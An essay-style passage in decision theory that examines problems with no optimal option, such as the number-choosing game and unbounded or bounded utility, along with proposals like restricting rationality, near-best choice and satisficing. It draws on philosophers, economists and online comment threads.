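Russell and Isaacs attribute the problem to Lin's ranking the gamble above all its possible outcomes, and say that their conclusion is compatible with infinite utilities. But if utilities are ordinary numbers with no upper limit, someone can always construct a gamble like Lin's from outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The argument therefore supports a bound on utility for an agent that maximises expected utility, measured in ordinary numbers.

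One reply is that rationality governs individual choices, not sequences of them. Hedden bases this view on his account of options. If Lin's options at any moment are the decisions she can make then, a whole sequence is never one of her options, and a loss that results from a sequence does not make any of her decisions irrational. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would also defeat a standard argument for Savage's sure-thing principle, which roughly says that if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. They are right that the reply has this consequence, though Hedden may accept it. His view, which seemed to help the finite-options argument, makes it harder to argue for bounded utility.

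Bounding utility also has a drawback. Krishnaswami points out that the value of an outcome could then not be the sum of how well each person fares, because with enough people that sum would exceed any bound. If John can save as many people from starvation as he likes, then once he had saved enough of them, saving the same number again would add almost no value.

More recent impossibility theorems make it harder to defend adding up welfare without limit. In 2023 Russell proved that three principles for ranking gambles conflict. The first ranks one gamble above another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Under the second, distant matters that the choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking. Under the third, large enough gains far away can make up for any loss nearby. Someone who adds up welfare without limit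 accepts the second and third, so must give up the first. Capping total value avoids this, but then whether a risk is worth taking can depend on how many people are living well in places nobody can affect. Since the theorem shows only that one of the principles must go, it does not settle whether utility should be bounded.

### Why a bound is not enough

Even if all these arguments for bounds succeed, a bound does not guarantee a best option, as the version of the number-choosing game limited to numbers below 100 showed. A comment under the post *Trust in Bayes* gives another example, in which utility is 1 − e^(−fun). Five units of fun give a utility of about 0.993, and ten give about 0.99995. More fun always increases utility, but utility never reaches 1. If an agent with this utility function could choose any amount of fun, it would face the number-choosing game again and have no best option.

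A decision problem can lack a best option even if it has only two possible outcomes. One of Armstrong's readers suggested a game in which you name a whole number n, then go to Hell with probability 1/n and to Heaven otherwise. A larger n always gives you a better chance of Heaven. To get a best option by limiting utility, one would have to allow only finitely many levels of expected utility, so that at some point the agent stops caring whether its chance of Hell is one in a trillion or one in two trillion. Another reader noted that this breaks the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility.

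The discussion under Armstrong's post describes a machine that somebody might actually build. It gets a utility of 1 if it makes one paperclip and then switches itself off for good, and 0 otherwise. If it can never be fully certain that it has made the paperclip, and checking carries no penalty, then one more check always improves its chances, but checking forever gives it a utility of 0. Wei Dai asked why anyone would give a machine this goal, and the reply was that a designer might naively think it safe, because the machine is supposed to do one small thing and then stop.

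Usul, one of casebash's commenters, suggested two ways to repair these problems by adding what is missing at the limit. One was to name 99.9 with the nines repeating forever, but as another commenter replied, that number is exactly 100, which the rules forbid. The other was to name a number infinitesimally smaller than 100. casebash answered that this is not a number in the ordinary sense, and that allowing it would not help because halving the infinitesimal gap gives a larger number still.

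Allowing 100 would create a different game, in which naming 100 is the best option. Someone offered every chance of Heaven short of certainty can't choose certainty, so a theory on which he should choose it is no use to him. In Armstrong's deal, the limit is staying in Hell for ever, which is available but is the worst option.

### Idealised agents and continuous choices

The argument from finite options is the only one of the three that reliably produces an optimum, and it holds for agents who have finitely many options that they can rank. Decision theory usually describes a different sort of agent. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* calls the standard theory an abstract model, in which an agent's degrees of belief obey all the rules of probability. No human being's degrees of belief do this. A theorist who ignores limits of memory and calculation when describing what an agent believes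 needs a reason to bring them back when the agent has to name a number. There may be a good reason, for example if the theory is meant to guide people who will write their answers on a form with two decimal places. But then the description of the problem should include that limit, since it can't be worked out from the fact that the agent is finite.

Many ordinary models also treat options as continuous, even though nobody can act with unlimited precision. On Muñoz's dial, for example, every higher setting is better until the dial reaches 1, where disaster strikes. A person can distinguish only finitely many settings by hand, so there is a highest one that they can reach safely. Someone with a steadier hand could go higher, and someone unsure how steady their hand is should stop lower. The best setting therefore depends on how precisely the person can turn the dial. A theorist who knows only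 how the dial works can't recommend a best setting, but still has to say whether 0.9 is good enough.

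## What follows if rationality is defined only where an optimum exists?

A theorist could also decline to call choices rational or irrational in problems that have no optimal option. A theorist who restricts the definition this way keeps the common definition of rationality wherever some option is optimal and, unlike one who appeals to finite agents, accepts that some problems have no optimal option.

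### Two versions of the proposal

Restricting rationality to problems with an optimal solution can mean two things. On one reading, the word "rational" does not apply where no option is optimal. Naming 7 in the number-choosing game is then neither rational nor irrational, much as one divided by zero is neither a large number nor a small one.

Under the conditional version, an agent is perfectly rational if it takes an optimal option whenever there is one. The number-choosing game has no optimal option, so any choice satisfies this condition. A player who names 7, names 1 or says nothing can still be perfectly rational.

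The commenter Slider proposed the conditional version in the thread under casebash's post. Slider called an option a "sucker option" if some other choice would bring more utility. An agent that never takes a sucker option cannot play the number-choosing game, because every number is a sucker option. Slider therefore suggested calling an agent perfect if it avoids sucker options whenever it can. In reply, casebash said that an agent that takes a sucker option isn't perfect, but granted that this followed from casebash's own definition and that a different definition would give a different result.

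Either version blocks the argument that no agent can be perfectly rational. Restriction limits that argument's first premise to problems in which some option maximises utility, so the number-choosing game is no longer a counterexample. (Excluding problems designed to punish a particular agent would be a separate step. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes how to construct one for any agent, but such problems may well have a best option.)

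### Restriction in choice theory

Economists have long worked with a restriction of this kind. In choice theory they describe an agent by a choice function, a rule that takes each menu of options and returns those the agent might choose. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) calls this arguably the most basic model of individual and collective choice. The function must return at least one option from every menu in its domain. Mongin (2000) says in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that choice theorists universally accept this requirement. If an agent chooses nothing from a menu, they leave the function undefined there instead of recording an empty choice, so the theory does not cover that menu.

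The requirement that an optimum exist is easy to meet when menus are finite and preferences are orderly. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Theory of Choice* define an agent's choices from a menu as the optimal options on it. If the agent prefers larger numbers, the menu of all whole numbers has no optimal option, so the rule returns nothing and is not a choice function. The notes avoid this problem in their central theorem about choice by assuming finitely many alternatives.

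In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean warns his students that when the set of alternatives is infinite, an agent's best options may not be well defined on every menu. He says theorists can avoid this problem fairly easily by considering only choices from finite menus, even if the full set of options is infinite. He later allows compact menus too, relying on the extreme value theorem.

The theory of consumer demand needs still less. *The Existence of Choice Functions* (Mukherji, 1977) defines a choice function as existing if every non-empty compact set of alternatives has a best element. Demand exists if there is a best element in each budget set, the set of bundles of goods that a consumer can afford. Lecture slides from Columbia University list three conditions that together guarantee one: the consumer's preferences are continuous, the budget set is closed, and the budget set is bounded. The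 set is closed because she may spend exactly her whole income, and bounded because every good has a price above zero. If one good were free and she always wanted more of it, she would have no best bundle, just as there is no best number in the number-choosing game.

### The case for following the economists

Excluding menus that have no optimal option keeps useful theorems true. Many theorists regard a condition called alpha as a minimum requirement of rationality. An agent satisfies alpha if any option it would choose from a large menu is also one it would choose from every smaller menu drawn from the large one that contains that option. Mongin repeats Sen's example that a world champion who is Pakistani must also be the champion of Pakistan.

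An agent that always takes the larger of two numbers cannot satisfy alpha in the number-choosing game. Suppose it names 7. Since it chose 7 from the menu of all numbers, alpha requires it to accept 7 from a menu of only 7 and 8, but there it takes 8. The same happens whatever number it names. A theorist who wants to keep both alpha and the agent's preference for larger numbers has to exclude the game from the problems the theory covers.

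If rationality is defined only where an optimum exists, anyone who assumes a perfectly rational agent must check that the problem has an optimum. Although casebash believed that the game refutes perfect rationality, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* gives much the same practical advice. It recommends proving that a perfectly rational agent exists for the relevant class of problems before assuming one. In reply to a critic, casebash said this would take one additional line in a proof, which would cite a general result. The line is worth adding because economists and game theorists assume utility maximisers so often that they may come to expect the assumption to work everywhere.

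Defining rationality only where an optimum exists does not make it trivial in those problems. As Mongin points out, a proof that an agent could maximise doesn't show that it does. An agent can still be irrational by choosing a suboptimal option.

The economists' example is less persuasive, however, when the question is what an agent should do. Mongin distinguishes optimisation as a principle for the agent to follow from optimisation as a principle for the theorist who models the agent. A theorist can set aside a menu with no best option and study another, but an agent facing that menu still has to do something. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes require the list of alternatives to be exhaustive, so if coffee and tea are on offer, having neither is also an alternative. By that convention, an agent that refuses to name a number has chosen to get nothing, and a theorist can't justify leaving its choice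 undefined by saying it made none.

Leaving out menus can also hide a fault in the agent. In Dean's example, someone chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If the three pairs are the only menus, these choices satisfy alpha, although no utility function fits them. If the menu of all three options is included, any choice from it violates alpha. For instance, if the person picks x, alpha requires x to be acceptable when only x and z are on offer, but the person chose only z from that pair.

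Someone whose preferences run in this cycle has a best option in each pair but none on the menu of three. Restricting rationality to menus with a best option therefore excludes the one menu that exposes the problem, and on the conditional version this person may be perfectly rational. Dean's solution is a stronger condition that compares choices across all the available menus. Roughly, if a chain of choices shows that x is at least as good as y, no choice may show that y is strictly better than x. A defender of restriction can do something similar by requiring orderly preferences as well as optimal choices. This rules out the cycle but doesn't affect the number-choosing game, where the player's preferences are already orderly.

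### Stopping at 1

If restriction allows any choice in the number-choosing game, an agent that names 1 ranks equally with one that names a billion. casebash makes this harder to accept by having the agent lose a million utility before the game begins. An agent that then names 1 finishes 999,999 below where it was before the loss, which casebash describes as a horrible fate that it could easily have avoided. Naming two million would have left it a million ahead. Under the conditional version, naming 1 is still compatible with perfect rationality.

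The debt subtracts a million from every outcome and leaves the options ranked exactly as before, so this is the original game on a shifted scale. Defending the conditional version by pointing this out makes its problem worse, because anyone who accepts stopping at 1 in the original game then has to accept it here too, where it leaves the player almost a million in debt.

The commenter Silver_Swift thought that the answer might be to exclude problems with no optimal solution. Because no realistic problem of this kind came to mind, Silver_Swift wrote that there might be no practical difference between a perfectly rational agent and one that takes the optimal solution if there is one and otherwise "explodes violently". A definition of rationality that applies only where an optimum exists does permit the second agent's behavior.

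The silent version does better here because it doesn't call the agent in debt rational. Its defender can say that the agent did worse than it might have, and even that the agent was foolish. But if "foolish" means that the agent reasoned badly about how to get what it wanted, that is what people usually mean by "irrational". If it means only that the agent got less than it could have, the word also applies to the player who named a billion.

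A rule requiring a "reasonably large" number, or an option close to the best, would forbid stopping at 1, but it would change the ideal rather than restrict where it applies.

### Adding options removes the criticism

casebash's other example begins with a menu of two options, 999 utility and a million. An agent that takes 999 is plainly irrational. Now add all the other finite numbers to the menu. No option is optimal any longer, so restriction gives no ground for calling the agent irrational if it takes 999. The million is still available and is better than 999 by as much as before. The only change is that there are now many more ways to do better than 999, which is a strange reason to stop criticising the agent for taking it.

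Restriction shares this feature with any theory that allows a player to name some number in the game but forbids taking that number when the only alternative is larger. For example, a theory that accepted every number above a billion would accept two billion in the game but not when the only alternative was three billion. The strict standard avoids this only by forbidding every number in the game. Unlike the billion threshold, restriction counts no option in the game as irrational, even the worst.

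A tiny change to a problem can have the same effect. One commenter on casebash's follow-up post imagined finding a perfect counterfeiting machine. The more you print, the larger your share of the world's buying power, but it never reaches 100%. Printing 99 times the existing money supply gives you 99% of the new total, and printing 999 times gives you 99.9%. Suppose you care only about your share and printing is free. There is then no best amount to print, so under this definition printing a single note isn't irrational. If the ink for each note costs you even a tiny amount, there is a best amount, and printing only one note is irrational. The cost of the ink would hardly affect what a sensible person did with the machine, so it should not determine whether printing only one note is irrational.

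Restriction can keep us from calling a bad choice irrational even when there are only a few options. Ashraf had no optimal option because he could not rank saving Nineveh against saving a thousand people. Restriction therefore gives no ground for calling him irrational even if he allowed the destruction of Iraq, which was worse than either. A defender can avoid this result by excluding only problems in which every option is dominated, which would still exclude the number-choosing game. Slider's wording suggests this version, since a sucker option is one that some other option beats.

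### A small chance of playing the game

The difficulties so far arise within problems that have no best option, but such problems can also affect ordinary choices made before them. Suppose an agent must first choose between A, worth 5, and B, worth 3. Whichever it chooses, it then has a 0.01 probability of playing the number-choosing game. Its policy consists of the first choice and the number x it will name if it plays. The policy is worth 5 + 0.01x if it starts with A and 3 + 0.01x if it starts with B.

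| First choice | Number to name | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 15 |
| B | 1,000 | 13 |
| B | 1,300 | 16 |
| A | 1,600 | 21 |

No policy is optimal, because adding 1 to the number always adds 0.01 to the expected utility. A policy that starts with B has higher expected utility than one that starts with A if its number is more than 200 higher. Under the silent version, rationality is therefore undefined for every policy, so we can't even say that an agent should choose A over B. Under the conditional version, a perfectly rational agent may take B.

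The problem remains however unlikely the game is, unless its probability is exactly zero. If the chance of playing is one in a billion, a policy can make up for the 2 utility lost by choosing B if its number in the game is more than two billion higher. An agent that gives any nonzero probability to playing such a game therefore has no optimal policy for its life as a whole. If restriction applies to whole policies, nothing this agent does can be irrational, even in everyday decisions, although restriction was intended to exclude only a few strange problems.

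The result is especially hard to defend when utility is bounded. Suppose the later game allows any number from 0 up to, but not including, 100. Every policy that starts with A is then worth at least 5, so it beats every policy that starts with B, all of which are worth less than 4. But policies that start with A can get arbitrarily close to 6 without reaching it, so there is still no optimal policy, and restriction still gives no reason to choose A.

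### Comparing policies that end alike

The obvious repair is to compare policies that differ only in their first choice. A is the better first choice if it is better than B whenever the same plan follows both. In the example, 5 + 0.01x is greater than 3 + 0.01x for every x, so the agent should choose A. Rationality then applies to one part of a policy if some option for that part is optimal whatever the rest of the policy is. It still does not apply to the number the agent names, because after choosing A, the agent could always do better by naming a larger number.

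This repair works for most everyday choices. What you have for breakfast, for example, rarely affects whether you will play a game with endless options, or its payoffs. But the repair fails when an early choice does affect the later game.

Suppose choosing B raises the chance of playing from 0.01 to 0.02. The expected payoff for an agent that names x is now 5 + 0.01x if it starts with A and 3 + 0.02x if it starts with B, so A is better when x is below 200 and B when x is above 200. The agent can't tell which to choose until it knows what number it will name, and restriction gives no account of what number a rational agent would name.

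The agent could predict its own behaviour, as Stuart Armstrong's agent did when deciding how long to stay in Hell. If it knows that it always names 100, it should choose A. But it should choose A because it would waste a better chance of playing, and a definition of rationality restricted to problems with an optimum gives no grounds for criticising that waste.

The repair also gives no answer if the game can follow only one of the choices. Suppose A is worth 5 and ends there, while B is worth 3 and gives a 0.01 chance of playing. No policy that starts with A includes naming a number, so there are no matching policies to compare. Yet B followed by naming 1,000 is worth 13, more than A's 5. To recommend B, a defender needs another rule, which rejects a first choice if a single policy that starts differently beats every policy that starts with that choice. This rule gives the right answer here,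 but it doesn't help when both choices can lead to the game and B doubles the chance of playing, because every policy that starts with either choice then loses to some policy that starts with the other.

Defenders must also say when two policies count as having the same later part. casebash imagines selling an agent the right to play the number-choosing game. An agent that always names the same number, X, will refuse to pay more than X, although it could profit at any price by naming a larger number. A more flexible agent might pay any price P and then name X + P. If policies count as having the same later part when they name the same number, paying less is always better. If they count as having the same later part when they follow the same rule, the effect of the price depends on the rule. Under the rule "name X plus whatever you paid", the price makes no difference because the agent always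 nets X. Under a rule that raises the number by more than the price, the agent does better by paying more, and casebash notes that such an agent might pay to be charged extra. The repair should therefore match policies by the number named, not by the rule.

The flexible agent is also easy to exploit, at least for a while. casebash suggests buying back the agent's right to play for X + P + 1, selling it again for X + P plus a billion, and repeating this. The agent loses almost a billion in the first exchange but expects to recover the money by naming a larger number. It does recover the money if it eventually plays, but if the trading never ends, its losses grow without limit. No policy for the whole series is optimal, so on the conditional version a perfectly rational agent may keep trading. casebash concluded that if choices like these count as perfectly rational, perfect rationality is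 very different from what we might expect.

### When the agent doesn't know whether an optimum exists

The agent in a decision problem may not be able to tell whether it has an optimal option, even though the theorist who made up the problem can usually prove whether it does. In an altruistic version of the number-choosing game, also from casebash's follow-up post, the player names a number and relieves that much suffering. The total suffering in the universe may be finite, but the player cannot rule out any amount, however large.

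This game has many optimal options if we judge them by their actual results, since any number at least as large as the total amount of suffering relieves all of it. But no option maximizes expected utility, because a larger number always has some chance of relieving more. When the player's expected total is finite, the expected relief approaches that total as the number grows but never reaches it, as in the game with numbers below 100.

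Suppose rationality is defined only where an optimum in fact exists. Rationality then applies to the altruistic game, and a perfectly rational player must name a large enough number. Any number might turn out to be too small, so whether a choice is rational would depend on luck, and nobody could guarantee being perfectly rational. This is close to the conclusion that the restriction was supposed to avoid.

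Using expected utility fits better with the rest of decision theory, which judges a choice by what the agent had reason to believe. But then even a slight doubt can stop the definition from applying. Imagine a game in which an agent receives as much utility as the number it names, but there may be a cap of 1,000, above which it receives nothing. If the agent is certain of the cap, naming 1,000 is optimal. If it is only 99% sure, naming a million has an expected utility of 10,000 and naming two million has 20,000. No number is best, so the agent can't use the restricted definition to choose.

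An agent that knew the definition, and wanted above all to be perfectly rational by the facts, could reason that it must name exactly 1,000 to be perfect if there is a cap, and that no number can make it imperfect if there is no cap. It would then name 1,000 whatever the probability of a cap, even if it were 99% sure that there was none and naming a billion would bring an expected 990 million. To choose sensibly, the agent needs a reason to prefer the billion to 1,000 even though neither number is optimal, and neither version of restriction provides one.

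## Can the ideal be lowered to an option that is undominated, near-best or good enough?

Someone who names 1 in the number-choosing game has chosen badly, and a definition of rationality that covers only problems with an optimal option can't explain why. A lower standard might explain it, if some options meet that standard even when none is optimal and the bad options still fail it. The main candidates require an option that no other option beats, one that comes close to the supremum, or one that is good enough. Other proposals have the agent choose a lottery over numbers, or an endless list of numbers, instead of a single number.

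### Undominated options

Amartya Sen holds that a rational agent may take any undominated option. Ashraf may save either Nineveh or the thousand people, but he may not let Iraq be destroyed. *Optimization and Beyond* explains that a finite menu contains an undominated option if the agent's preferences have no cycles, even when the agent cannot compare every pair.

Sen also suggests that an agent could treat undominated options it cannot rank as if they were equally good. This is convenient when choosing from one menu, but the ties are inconsistent across menus. An agent who can't rank saving a life against either $1,000 or $2,000 would treat saving the life as equally good as each sum, even though the agent prefers $2,000 to $1,000.

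Jitendranath (2024), in *Hard choices*, denies that any rule justifies a choice between options the agent cannot compare. His examples include deciding whether to become a parent and deciding which of your two children to educate when you can afford to educate only one. Economists use decision rules to explain what people do in such cases. But people also want to defend their choices, and a rule may explain a choice without justifying it. One can accept this and still think that Ashraf should rule out the destruction of Iraq. If Jitendranath is right, though, Ashraf has no justification for saving the city in particular.

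Isaac Levi's rule gives one reason to doubt Sen's. Levi lets an agent have several utility functions, each a permissible way of evaluating the options, and counts every weighted average of them as permissible too. The agent may take an option only if it is best according to at least one of these. Suppose you rate three jobs from 0 to 10 for interest and for pay. Job A scores 10 and 0, job B scores 0 and 10, and job C scores 4 and 4. If you have no settled way of weighing interest against pay, C is not worse than A, because it pays better, and not worse than B, because it is more interesting. Sen's rule therefore allows C. But whatever weights you use, either A or B scores at least 5 and C scores only 4, so Levi's rule excludes C. Taking C is hard to justify unless you value balance for its own sake, which these ratings leave out.

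Jitendranath is more lenient about cycles than about incomparability. In *Optimization and Beyond* he argues that someone who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a may treat all three as equally good and pick any of them. He replaces the agent's ranking with its transitive closure, which counts one option as at least as good as another whenever a chain of preferences leads from the first to the second. In a cycle, a chain leads from each option to every other, so they all tie for best.

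None of these rules selects anything in the number games, where every option is dominated. The preferences contain no cycle to turn into a tie, and Levi's use of several utility functions doesn't help if they all rank larger numbers higher. Jitendranath assumes a finite set of options, so his rules weren't meant for these games. Every choice in them fails a standard that requires an undominated option, just as it fails the strict standard.

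### Near-best options

An option is near-best, or ε-optimal, if its utility falls short of the supremum by no more than ε, a fixed positive amount. In the game with numbers below 100, the supremum is 100. If ε is 0.01, naming 99.99 is near-best, and so is naming any permitted number above it. Naming 1 is not near-best, because it falls short by 99.

A near-best option always exists when the supremum of the options' utilities is finite. The supremum, s, is the least number that no option's utility exceeds. For any ε above zero, s − ε is smaller than s, so some option's utility must exceed s − ε, and that option is near-best. The argument fails only for ε = 0, where the agent would have to reach s itself.

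The same reasoning applies to the game in which you name a number n and go to Hell with probability 1/n, and otherwise to Heaven. If Heaven has a utility of 1 and Hell 0, the supremum of expected utility is 1, and naming 1,000 brings you within 0.001 of it. Theorists of sequential choice also apply this near-best standard to whole policies.

A reader of *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* asked whether, if nobody can reach perfection, the closest value to it becomes the new perfection, but then noticed that this value would be out of reach too. In the game where every value is below 100, there is no closest value, since 99.99 is closer than 99.9 and 99.999 is closer still. Fixing ε in advance avoids the regress because the agent only has to get within ε of 100, rather than as close as possible.

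casebash replied to this reader that whatever number you pick, someone else could have done a million times better, so you are infinitely far from perfect rationality. That is true of the original game, where there is no finite supremum for an option to be near. However large we make ε, every number falls short of some other number by more than that.

Letting the agent stop when the next step would add less than ε doesn't rescue the standard in the original game, because the next whole number always adds 1. Where the rule does tell the agent to stop, it can do so much too early, because many small steps can add up to a large gain. Suppose naming n brings a utility of ln n, the natural logarithm of n, which grows without limit but ever more slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds only about 0.001, but going from 1,000 to a million adds about 6.9, and large enough numbers add more than any amount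 you specify.

Even when utility is bounded, "within 0.01 of the supremum" has no meaning until someone fixes the unit, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number leaves its preferences unchanged. Suppose an agent names a number below 100 and receives that much utility. If we divide every utility by 10,000, the supremum falls from 100 to 0.01, and naming 1 comes within 0.01 of it. A theorist can prevent this by tying the unit to something definite, such as the difference between a day with a headache and a day without one.

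Another solution is to measure the shortfall as a share of the range of utilities in the problem. If the permitted numbers run from 0 up to but not including 100, an agent that must come within 1% of the range has to name at least 99. Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect this result, but adding a terrible option does. If the menu also contains an option worth −9,900, the range grows to 10,000, and 1% of that is 100, so the agent may now name 0. An agent shouldn't be allowed to do so much worse merely because the menu now includes a disaster it can easily avoid, so a fixed unit is better than a share of the range.

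casebash saw the appeal of lowering "perfect" to something achievable, but objected that other agents could then outperform a perfect agent. A player who names 99.995 does better than one who names 99.99, though both are near-best. That is a good reason not to use the word "perfect" for either of them. It is a weaker reason to call either irrational, because neither could have gained more than 0.01 by choosing differently.

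### Options that are good enough

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set threshold, whether or not a better one is available. A threshold can be set without reference to a supremum, so satisficing can apply to the original number-choosing game. Herbert Simon used the idea to explain how people with limited reasoning ability make decisions. Michael Slote makes the stronger claim that satisficing can be rational even without such limits.

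Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that seems tasty and nutritious enough. An optimiser looks at all the meals, or stops when the chance of finding a better one no longer justifies looking further. They may choose the same meal, but the optimiser has to estimate how likely a better meal is and how much better it would be, while the satisficer only has to know what would be adequate.

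Satisficing can be the better policy over a whole life, because searching for the best option, or even for the best moment to stop searching, may use up time that would do more good elsewhere. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it.

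This defence doesn't extend to the number games, where the player already knows what every number would bring and loses nothing by naming a larger one. Slote's version might, because he thinks a rational person can turn down an option they know to be better. He describes someone selling a house who accepts the first good offer, even though waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk. Schmidtz answers that the seller seems sensible to us because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets. Slote can't remove the risk from the example and assume our judgement would stay the same.

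Schmidtz then considers a case without any search. Two offers arrive at once, for $200,000 and $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger sum. The seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too.

Slote replies that rational people don't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. A woman may grab a blouse from her closet without being able to say why she took that one. Schmidtz agrees that she may leave the choice to impulse, especially if she is late for a train. But he points out that she has not compared two blouses and deliberately taken the worse one, which he thinks would be irrational. James Dreier also rejects satisficing as an account of rational choice, though he thinks it makes sense in ethics.

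Schmidtz is right about the two offers, but his argument has much broader consequences. He holds that a choice is rational only if the agent did not recognise clearly better reasons for choosing one of the alternatives. Anyone who names 7 in the number-choosing game recognises that 8 would be better. If Schmidtz's condition applies there, every choice is irrational, even a satisficing one, just as it is under the strict standard.

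### Opening the wine

Schmidtz responds to this problem with John Pollock's example of EverBetter Wine, whose immortal owner can always wait another day to drink it. He suggests that a rational owner might resolve to drink the wine by the end of the year and then choose New Year's Eve. The owner can't show that New Year's Eve is better than the day after. But he also faces a broader choice between picking some day and never picking one, and picking some day is better. His choice is rational from this broader point of view, even though nothing favours the particular day he picked.

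Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used "picking" to mean choosing between options when you would rather take one than neither and don't care which. Schmidtz drops the requirement that you don't care. The owner of the wine would rather drink it on any given day than on the day before, so he is never indifferent between two days, but he still has to pick one.

The account explains why the owner should not wait forever, but not why he should not open the bottle tonight, since tonight is also some day or other. Similarly, a player who names 1 passes Schmidtz's broader test, because naming 1 is better than naming nothing. The deadline helps only once the owner has set it. New Year's Eve is the best day this year, but a deadline ten years away would have given him a better wine, and one a hundred years away a better wine still. Choosing a deadline therefore has the same structure as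 choosing a day.

Cliff Landesman gives a higher-stakes example. You invest money in a charitable trust, and when you end the trust, the money goes to an organisation fighting famine and poverty. You expect the money to grow somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, so ending the trust later always relieves more misery, but you relieve none if you never end it.

Whether the trust has no best date depends on what the donor wants from it. Suppose the money grows by 5% a year and the need by 4%, and the trust could now meet one millionth of the need. After about 1,440 years it could meet the whole need. A donor who cares only about the proportion of misery relieved would then have no reason to wait longer, but one who cares about the total amount would, because the need keeps growing and the trust could relieve more of it each year.

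A satisficing donor sets a target instead, such as ending the trust once it can feed a certain region for ten years. The donor then avoids waiting forever and doesn't have to work out how much good every possible date would do. Such calculations are often impossible in ordinary life, especially when the benefits are of different kinds, so satisficing is also useful outside puzzles about wine and trusts. But the donor still needs a reason to choose that target rather than a higher one.

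### Is every threshold arbitrary?

*Optimization and Beyond* objects that any threshold for "good enough" would be arbitrary. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* gives this objection some force with the altruistic version of the number-choosing game, in which you name a number and relieve that much suffering. You name an enormous number, and the gamemaker then takes you to a planet where a dictator is torturing the inhabitants. The gamemaker tells you that they would have been spared if you had named a number larger by a million. You might answer that your number was large enough, but the inhabitants could reasonably ask why you drew the line just short of them.

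One reply is that an arbitrary line can still be reasonable. A country has good reasons to set a voting age, and it may reasonably choose 18 even if nothing makes 18 better than 18 and a month. The owner of the wine likewise has a good reason to pick a day, and New Year's Eve is as easy to settle on as any.

A threshold can also be useful even if it is vague. Schmidtz admits he can't define "good enough" precisely, and notes that people raise their standards as their expectations rise. But he thinks the idea has some objective content, since people seldom think well of options that are likely to lead to disease, imprisonment or early death. Critics can point out that subtracting 1 from an acceptable number never seems to make it unacceptable, and that enough such steps lead from a billion down to 1. But the same puzzle arises when we remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and few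 people conclude from this that there are no heaps.

These replies work better for one number game than for the other. A voting age can be too high as well as too low, so reasons on both sides keep it within a range. In the number games, nothing counts against going higher. But in the game below 100, it hardly matters exactly where a high threshold falls, because someone who stops at 99.99 gives up less than 0.01. Schmidtz similarly says that the less we care about the gap between a satisfactory brand of toothpaste and the best one, the more reason we have to settle for a satisfactory one.

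In the original game, the gap is unlimited wherever the player stops. A threshold of a billion gives the player a reason not to name 1, but then the player needs a reason for not choosing a threshold of a trillion. It is no use saying that the player wants only a billion, because utility already measures everything the player wants. At most, something outside the game can set a minimum. A player who has just lost a million utility, for instance, has an obvious reason to name at least a million. That rules out some terrible choices without showing that any number is high enough. (Philosophers of religion disagree in a similar way about whether a perfect creator could settle for a good enough world.)

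### Leaving the number to chance

A player who doesn't want to pick an arbitrary number can flip a coin until it lands heads and name 2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. As in the St. Petersburg game, the expected utility is infinite, so by this measure the lottery beats naming any number outright. It is still not the best plan, since adding 1 to every result would be better.

The lottery also tends to produce small numbers. Half the time the player names 2, and three times in four the number is 4 or less. The number reaches a million only if n is at least 20, and the chance of that is 1 in 524,288. Someone who names a million will nearly always do better than someone who uses the lottery.

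Requiring only that a plan have infinite expected utility would not help either, since some very poor plans do. An agent could name 1 with a probability of 99.9999% and otherwise use the lottery. This plan would pass the test because even a tiny chance of an infinite expected utility makes the expected utility of the whole plan infinite.

In the thread under casebash's post, kithpendragon suggested picking a positive number at random, with each number's probability proportional to its size. This is impossible, because the probabilities would add up to infinity instead of 1. Any way of picking a positive number at random must make very large numbers rare.

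In the game where the player picks a number below 100, every lottery over those numbers is also dominated, because the player can improve it by replacing each result with the number halfway between that result and 100.

Randomising has a clearer purpose when the agent faces another player. In casebash's Unlimited Swap game, one player starts with an item worth 1 and the other with an item worth 2. The player with the worse item can keep it, which ends the game, or swap items, which gives the other player the same choice. If both players keep swapping forever, neither gets anything. Swapping forever is the best plan against an opponent who will eventually give in, but it earns nothing against one who never will. casebash suspected that a player could do well by randomising between swapping forever and stopping after a large number of swaps, but thought that raising this number would always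 improve the plan, so no number is best.

### Endless lists of better choices

If no single choice is optimal, perhaps an endless list of choices can be. By jimrandomh's test, a list of ever better choices is optimal if, for every possible choice, it eventually reaches one at least as good. In the game of naming a number below 100, the list 99, 99.9, 99.99, ... is optimal because it eventually passes any permitted number. So does the list 50, 75, 87.5, ..., which halves the distance to 100 each time, so it is also optimal. The list 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... is not optimal because it never gets past 2.

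This standard is useful for judging methods of improving a decision. A method that produces the third list will leave the agent below 2 however long it runs, while the other two methods will eventually get as close to 100 as anyone could ask. If the agent can't control when it must act, for example because of a deadline it can't foresee, it can follow one of the better methods and use the latest entry on the list then.

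But an agent that must act once has to use one entry on the list, and the standard doesn't specify which. In the original game, even a list that begins with a trillion entries below 2 can be optimal if it later grows without limit. An agent that follows this list and stops early will do very badly. Deciding how far along the list to go is the number-choosing game again, since every later entry is better than the ones before.

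The agent also should not treat an optimal list as an instruction to keep going. In the coin game, the plans to flip once, twice, three times and so on form an optimal list, since each has a higher expected utility than the one before. An agent that tried to follow the whole list would flip forever and almost certainly lose everything.

### Buying the right to play

Casebash imagined agents buying the right to play the original game. These agents are satisficers, and their trades show that a fixed stopping rule can have odd results. Suppose 1,000 is good enough for them. The table shows what agents with three rules would gain overall at three prices, measured in utility.

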